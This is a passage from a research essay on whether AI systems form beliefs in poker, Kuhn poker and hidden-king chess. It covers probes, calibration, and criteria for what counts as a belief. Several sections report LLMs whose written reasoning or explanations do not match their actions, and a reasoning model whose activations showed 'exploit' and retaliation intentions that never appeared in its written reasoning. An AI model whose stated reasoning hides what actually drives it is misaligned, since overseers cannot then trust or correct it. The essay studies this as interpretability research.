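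The other two models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote out their reasoning before answering. Their stated beliefs were much more accurate, the letter bias mostly disappeared, and their updates stayed coherent for longer, although they still deteriorated. The weak play of the three open models is therefore not typical of language models in general. Nobody outside the companies can steer the two stronger models, so it is not known whether their decoded beliefs also influence their actions more.

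### Stated beliefs in poker

Two-player poker allows a more direct comparison with the card-only and strategy-aware posteriors. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain computed both posteriors and compared them with 1,084 beliefs stated by Llama-3.1-70B. The stated beliefs were closer to the card-only posterior, which suggests that the model made little use of the betting.

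The difference was small, at 0.014 in Jensen-Shannon distance (the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence). Its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.011 to 0.017, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Although the model was closer to the card-only posterior, it was still not close to it. The model gave the weakest class of hands a probability of 17%, while the Bayesian calculation gave 66%. Two ranges that differed by this much in a single position would be at least 0.43 apart, about 30 times the reported difference. The model's main problem was that it gave strong hands far too much probability.

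The model's updates had a correlation of only about 0.06 with those that Bayes' rule required, and they were three to six times too large. They also stayed about the same size however strong the evidence was, which Ilanyan and Jain call "belief inertia". By contrast, Sobotka and colleagues found that the updates in Llama's decoded beliefs became too small as the game went on. The two studies used different games and reference strategies, so it is unclear whether, in the same hand, the updates in a model's stated beliefs could be too large while those in its decoded beliefs are too small. Fitting a probe in Ilanyan and Jain's environment would answer this.

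Other poker studies examine what models write about their opponents and their own decisions. In *Readable Minds*, Lin and Hou (2026) had three copies of Claude play 100 hands at a time while keeping notes on each other. The notes became quite elaborate, with entries such as "Doyle folds to aggression on the turn". But of 56 descriptions that the researchers could check, only 55.4% were right about the direction in which the opponent differed from the rest of the table, not significantly better than chance.

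The fluency of the notes is a poor guide to their accuracy, although the more emphatic descriptions tended to be of players who deviated more from the average (correlation 0.36). Accurate notes were also hard to write here, because all the players were the same model and may have differed very little.

Models' explanations of their own actions have a similar weakness. In *TriEx*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had language models explain each Hold'em decision before acting, then checked the explanations against the action, the hand's equity and the price of a call. Before the flop, the explanations were mostly consistent with these facts. After the flop, when decisions become more complicated, more explanations contained contradictions or left out beliefs that the decision seemed to require. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* also identifies a "knowing–doing" gap, in which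 a model's written reasoning supports one action but the model takes another.

### Confident captures in hidden-king chess

Confidence is hard to judge in poker, because even a perfect player is often wrong about a particular card. *Confident at the moment of action* (Joshi, 2026) used a chess variant in which each player secretly chooses which of their pieces is royal, and capturing the opponent's royal piece wins the game. On every turn, the model chose a move and listed the squares where it thought the opponent's royal piece might be, with a probability for each.

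Joshi looked at captures on squares that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had given at least a 50% probability of holding the royal piece. If these probabilities had been calibrated, at least half the captures should have taken it. Only 1 of 62 did (none of the 22 in a first batch of games and 1 of the 40 in a second).

Four other configurations did better, though on much smaller samples:

| Model | Confident captures that were right |
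|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1 of 62 (2%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 2 of 14 (14%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7 of 24 (29%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash, with a larger output limit | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 of 8 (50%) |

Flash-Lite may be an unusually bad case, since Joshi notes that it was the worst calibrated of 15 models on a separate benchmark. The captures are also a biased sample, because a piece that is easy to capture is less likely to be the one the opponent is protecting.

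Joshi found no method that reliably beat spreading the probability evenly over the opponent's pieces when the rules alone didn't reveal the royal piece. The opponent changed its royal piece at nearly random times, and even a hand-built tracker with access to the game's internal state did no better. The models may therefore have had no way to find the piece. If so, the correct belief was close to an even spread, and giving any piece a probability above 50% was a mistake, even if the guess turned out to be right. As in poker, a reference belief can show whether a guess was justified as well as whether it was correct.

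The stated beliefs also had little connection with the moves. Among the 91 captures where Flash-Lite had listed at least two squares, 74% were on a square it had not listed, about the share expected if the lists and captures were unrelated. In one game, the model gave two squares probabilities of 70% and 20%, then captured a piece on a third square for ordinary tactical reasons. The model won because that piece happened to be the royal one, so its win rate would not have shown how good its beliefs were.

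### What an answer can reveal about the activations

An accurate answer shows that the model can work out the belief when asked, but not that the belief was in the activations beforehand. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) makes this objection to experiments that ask a language model about a secret value it has supposedly chosen. The model may settle on a value only when asked, so a change in its answers over time need not mean that an earlier belief has changed. In poker, a question about the opponent's card could likewise trigger a calculation that the model never does when it is only choosing a bet.

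An inaccurate answer does not show that the belief is missing, either. In four of the five comparisons by Sobotka and colleagues, the activations contained better information than the answers. A researcher who relied on Llama's answers would have underestimated what a probe could find.

A model's answers are still related to its activations. Sobotka and colleagues trained probes to predict what a model would answer if asked, using only its activations when it chose an action. In most cases, these answers were easier to decode than the true hidden facts. The model may therefore do similar processing when it answers the question and when it chooses an action, although the answers and activations could also both depend on the prompt in simple ways that have little to do with beliefs.

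Without access to the activations, a researcher can at least test whether a model's answers are consistent with its choices. In *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) run this test on diagnosis problems and derive conditions under which the stated probabilities cannot be a rational decision-maker's real beliefs. In Kuhn poker, suppose a model holding Q calls a bet after stating a 10% probability that its opponent has J, but folds to the same bet after stating a 40% probability. Calling becomes more attractive as J becomes more likely, so no attitude to risk or reward could justify both choices. Either the model is not acting on the probabilities it states, or its decisions are not rational.

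Written reasoning is a special case because a belief the model writes down becomes part of the input for everything it generates afterward. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) studied this in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, using a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model that played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against one of five scripted opponents. In this game, both players do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect, but each gains in the short run by defecting. The researchers interrupted the model's reasoning after every sentence and measured how likely it was to name each type of opponent and to choose each action.

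The model usually settled on a belief about its opponent before it settled on an action. Against an opponent who always cooperated, its answer about the opponent reached its final value a median of 40% of the way through the reasoning, while its choice of action settled only near the end. Changes in the belief also predicted later changes in the action better than the reverse. This supports the idea that written beliefs guide decisions, but the researchers did not test whether editing the beliefs changed the actions, and they describe the beliefs as one influence among several.

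Acting on a belief helps only if the belief is right. One opponent, tit-for-tat, copied the model's previous move, so the best reply was to cooperate. Reasoning barely improved how often the model identified this opponent, from 49% to 51%, but lowered the probability that it chose the best action from 71% to 35%. In 95% of the rounds that ended with the wrong identification, the model had reached the right answer earlier in its reasoning.

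Even long written reasoning left out some of what the researchers detected in the model's activations. They used a method that estimates, from the activations, which words a model is disposed to produce later. In one game, the method detected "exploit" 605 tokens before the word first appeared in the reasoning. In 71% of rounds, words about punishment and retaliation appeared in this readout but never in the written reasoning.

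## What agreement would show about learned beliefs

Suppose a researcher decodes a range from a poker network and finds that it matches the strategy-aware posterior in hand after hand. This would show that the network believes, for example, that its opponent probably has a pair of kings only if the network itself worked out the range, the network uses it, and a range worked out and used in this way counts as a belief.

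A match between decoded and Bayesian beliefs does not establish that the network computed those beliefs. *Before the Choice* (2026) points out that a deterministic model's input determines its activations, so the activations cannot contain information about the hand that the input lacks. A probe can show only that the network has put the input's information into a more convenient form, and showing this requires a comparison with the raw-input baseline.

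A network can learn the one weighted sum that predicts the next action without learning the full belief. This conflicts with Kamel and colleagues' argument that predicting the next token requires a network to carry at least as much information as the belief state.

Information can also be present without being a belief. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of tracks in the snow, which carry information about local wildlife although the snow has no beliefs about animals.

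### Four criteria, applied to cards

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for calling a representation belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each criterion is a matter of degree. They had in mind factual sentences such as "Paris is in France", for which nobody can calculate how confident a model ought to be, but a researcher can calculate this in a card game with scripted opponents.

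*Accuracy* means that decoded beliefs are mostly true on questions the model should be able to answer or, if they are probabilities, that they score well under a proper scoring rule. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead, but decided that reasonableness is too hard to test in models trained on the internet. They allow that it might suit models trained on synthetic data. Scripted poker is a good example of such data. If player 2 holds Q, sees a bet and gives player 1 a 25% chance of holding J, that belief is reasonable even when player 1 does hold J. The right measurement is therefore the gap in bits between the decoded range and the true posterior.

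A probe's accuracy on one dataset can be misleading. Herrmann and Levinstein earlier tested probes that identified true statements with over 80% accuracy. When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. Testing a poker probe on large bets from frequent bluffers could expose the same fault.

*Coherence* means that the beliefs obey the laws of probability and stay the same when the question is only reworded. A softmax probe's probabilities sum to one whatever the network does, so their sum is not evidence of coherence. A better test would be to fit separate probes for the probability that the opponent has an ace, a king, both, or at least one of them, and check that the four answers are consistent with one another. Another test is to rename the suits throughout a record, which should change only the suit names in the decoded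 range. The card-only posterior would pass these tests, so coherence does not show that the network has learned anything from the betting.

Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether beliefs must also change in the right way over time, partly because methods for measuring this were still undeveloped. This requirement is hard to leave out in poker, where a bet matters only through the change in belief it causes. The Bayesian coherence coefficient and its slope measure that change.

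*Uniformity* means that one decoding method works across different subjects. In poker, testing for it means trying the probe on new boards and bet sizes. Herrmann and Levinstein call this requirement pragmatic because it concerns usefulness to the people reading the network. A network that stored the opponent's range differently on the flop and the river could still track the opponent's cards, so a failure of uniformity is weaker evidence against a belief than a failure of accuracy.

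*Use* means that the representation functions as a belief when the network produces its output. This is hard to test in a language model because its aims are unclear, and true beliefs help a model that is trying to deceive as much as one that is trying to inform. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds that a model that only converses takes no actions apart from its words, so when it contradicts itself there may be no way to tell which statement it believes. By contrast, a network trained to win chips has a known aim and takes real actions.

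In the Kuhn poker dataset with too many bluffs, a player 2 who holds Q should call a bet, because the probability that player 1 holds J is 1/3. If a researcher edits the decoded probability down to 1/5, the network should start folding Q. It should still always fold J and always call with K. If it began folding K, the edit would have changed something other than the belief.

Correlations between beliefs and actions cannot replace such edits. At the equilibrium with a = 1/3, when player 2 faces a bet, the probability it assigns to player 1 holding J should be 0% if player 2 holds J, 25% if it holds Q and 100% if it holds K. Player 2 also calls more often with higher cards, so the belief and the action are strongly correlated even in a network that looks only at its own card.

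A low correlation can be just as misleading. In the matrix games of *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, the decoded belief about the opponent had a correlation below 0.15 with Llama's and Qwen3's choices. Sobotka and colleagues explain that perfect play would also give a correlation near zero, because the payoffs varied between games, which changed the action that a given belief favoured.

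*Studying the neural representations of uncertainty* (Walker, Pohl and colleagues, 2022) describes a better correlational test, in which neuroscientists hold the stimulus fixed and check whether the uncertainty decoded from brain activity still predicts behaviour. This works because a brain responds slightly differently each time. A trained network normally responds the same way, but a researcher could train several networks from different random parameters and give them all the same record. If the networks with a higher decoded probability of J also called more often with Q, differences in the cards or the betting could not explain it.

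### A ladder of claims

"The network has learned a belief" can mean several things, some much stronger than others. The table lists these claims from weakest to strongest, with the evidence required for each and an alternative explanation that the evidence would not rule out.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The activations contain card information | A probe decodes the visible cards or the hand rank in new hands | The network copied its input |
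| Equity can be decoded | The probe beats an untrained network and the raw-input baseline | The network judges its own hand and ignores the betting |
| The decoded range shifts with the opponent's actions | With the visible cards fixed, different betting moves the range in the right direction | A rough association between large bets and strong hands |
| The shifts follow likelihood ratios | Log-odds updates have the right size, and networks trained against different opponents update differently | The network computes the range but does not use it |
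| Changing the representation changes play | Edits alter actions by the amount the new belief requires, and only where it matters | The network memorised how to treat familiar opponents |
| The belief carries over to new opponents | Updates and actions are right for strategies that were not in the training data | The new strategies are too similar to the old ones |

The 0.59 correlation that Kamel and colleagues found concerns only the claim that equity can be decoded, and it does not fully establish that claim without the baselines. The claims are also partly independent. For example, a network could act on a range that moves in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Edits to that range would then change the network's play, even though its updates did not follow likelihood ratios.

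Psychologists have faced a problem similar to that of new opponents. In *Bayesian transfer in a complex spatial localization task*, people learned to locate a target by combining what they knew about its usual position with cues of varying reliability. Good performance after training could have come from Bayesian inference or from a memorised table of responses, so the experimenters introduced a new, less reliable kind of cue. People doing Bayesian inference should rely on it less from the start, while people using a table would need a lot of feedback before they did so.

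A poker version could train a network against players who always bet K and bluff with J between 10% and 40% of the time, with enough earlier hands in each record to estimate the rate. After a bet, a player 2 holding Q should put the probability that the bettor has J between 9% and 29%. The test would use a new opponent who bluffs with J 60% of the time. The correct probability is then 37.5%, higher than any correct answer in training.

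If the decoded value is 33%, the network may still have reasoned correctly, because 33% is the right answer for a bluffing rate of 50%. *Are we really Bayesian?* criticises earlier experiments on people for not distinguishing faulty reasoning from poor probability estimates. The experiments measured how close behaviour came to the Bayesian optimum, which depends both on how well people had estimated the probabilities and on whether they transferred them to the new situation. The study used a score designed to separate the two and found that people transfer what they have learned, but imperfectly.

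### What counts as a belief

For a game theorist, beliefs are for making decisions. On this view, if a probe can decode the belief state from a network, and the network's decisions depend on that state, that is enough to say the network has beliefs.

In their appendix, Sobotka and colleagues defend a definition that requires even less. They define an internal belief as the estimate of a hidden game variable that a linear probe reads from the representation feeding into the choice of action. They argue that criteria such as coherence, uniformity and use are needed mainly where the right answers are unknown. Because the answers in games are known, Sobotka and colleagues make accuracy the main criterion. They deliberately leave out use so that they can first establish what information a model has, then ask whether the model acts on that information. They also say they do not mean belief in the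 sense used in cognitive science.

This definition suits their experiments but is too broad. A Kuhn poker network that only carried player 2's card and player 1's action forward to its decision would count as having a perfect Bayesian belief, because a softmax probe can compute the belief from those two inputs. The raw-input baseline guards against this, but it is not part of the definition.

Other philosophers define belief through behaviour. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) contrasts mentalists, who hold that degrees of belief are real mental states that help explain behaviour, with behaviourists, who treat them as formal constructs derived from an agent's choices. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes a related view, interpretationism, on which a system's beliefs are whatever would have to be true for its actions to promote its goals. On this view,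 DeepStack could have beliefs about its opponent's hand even though it stores no range for the opponent, provided that its play makes sense in light of those beliefs.

Card games are well suited to this approach. Economists can find out what people believe by offering them bets, but Herrmann and Levinstein note that a language model cannot be paid. A network trained to win chips can be offered bets in chips instead. Suppose player 2 holds Q and faces a one-chip bet from a scripted opponent whose strategy does not depend on the antes. With antes of one chip, calling is profitable if the probability that the opponent holds J is above 25%. The threshold rises to 33% with antes of half a chip and 40% with antes of a quarter. If a network that has learned to play with different antes calls at half a chip but folds at a quarter, it is behaving as if the probability were between 33% and 40%.

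The method reveals only the part of a belief that affects a choice, not what happens inside the network. For probing, it mainly shows that a network may have a belief in the behavioural sense even when a probe fails to decode a range.

The opposite worry is that a probe succeeds by finding a correlate that the network does not use. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B while the model was instructed to answer falsely. They ranked the features of a sparse autoencoder twice, by how closely they aligned with the probe and by how strongly they affected the model's answer. Only about 12% of the top features were on both lists. Removing these shared features changed the answer for 13% to 27% of statements, compared with 6% for the same number of features that ranked high only for alignment with the probe and 1% for random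 ones. The probe-only features had a larger effect on the probe's output than the shared features did.

Probe results can also mislead in the opposite direction. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision models that count objects. In the last layer, probes could read the count from positions that no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, replacing the activations at some positions changed the answer, even though probes found little information about the count there. A poker researcher who edited only the layer with the best probe score could therefore wrongly conclude that the network ignores its belief.

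A network might also use the opponent's range to predict the cards at the showdown but not to predict the next bet. Under criteria proposed by Harding, it would then represent the range only for the first task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that tying representation to a task makes claims about what a network represents less general. For poker, it is enough to report which outputs changed when the encoded range was edited.

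Hofweber and colleagues raise an objection that none of these experiments can answer. They hold that a belief is defective if it is false, whereas the internal states of a purely predictive model are defective only if they lead to bad predictions. If a software bug recorded some jacks as kings, a poker network would predict the records best by representing the wrong card, and its internal state would not be defective by that standard. Hofweber and colleagues accept that further training that rewards truthfulness could give a model real beliefs. Their objection is a reason to be careful with the word "belief", but the comparison with theory can still test whether a network computes the posterior and acts on it.

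### When the decoded belief and the theory disagree

A mismatch need not mean that the network has failed. Suppose player 2 holds Q and sees a bet. The researcher's reference, with a = 1/3, puts the probability of J at 25%, but the probe decodes 40%.

The reference strategy is the easiest thing to check. A probability of 40% would be correct if the players in the training data always bet K and bluffed with J two-thirds of the time. Player 1 would then bet in five-sixths of the hands where player 2 holds Q, instead of two-thirds, and counting the bets in those hands would reveal the difference.

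Even if the reference is right about the players, the network may have learned the wrong strategy for them. Walker and colleagues stress that an observer's uncertainty depends on the model of the world the observer assumes, which may be wrong. If the training data included records with player 1's cards visible, the researcher can show the network that player 1 has J and read its predicted chance of a bet. A prediction of 67% would mean that the network inferred correctly from a mistaken bluffing rate, while 33% would suggest an error in the inference or the probe.

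The belief after a check helps separate these cases. Player 1 never checks K under either bluffing rate, so the probability of J after a check should be 100%. A network that reacts too weakly to evidence could also reach 40% after a bet, but it would probably stay well below 100% after a check.

A network trained for reward may have dropped information that did not help it earn more. If so, the errors should occur mainly where the belief cannot affect the best action, as when player 2 holds J or K. To test this, a researcher could train a second network on the same game with a small extra reward for naming the opponent's card. If the belief could then be decoded in those positions, the first network was probably able to compute it too, but its training did not reward keeping it.

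The error may also arise because the probe assumes the wrong encoding of beliefs. If so, probing for log-odds instead of probabilities, or using a nonlinear probe, should remove the error without improving the raw-input baseline as much. Another check is to have the network predict the hidden card. If it gives J the correct 25% chance, it can compute the right belief and the probe has missed it.

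A real failure is the best explanation when the reference fits the players, the belief matters for the network's task, different probes agree on the wrong value, and the network's actions reflect the same error. The actions matter because a probe can hide a consistent mistake. If a network made every log-odds update half the correct size, a probe trained on the correct posteriors would learn to double it, and the decoded belief would look perfect. But the network would act on a 37% probability of J after a bet, when the correct probability is 25%. With antes of half a chip, this error would make it call when it should fold, but with antes of a quarter of a chip it would still fold correctly.
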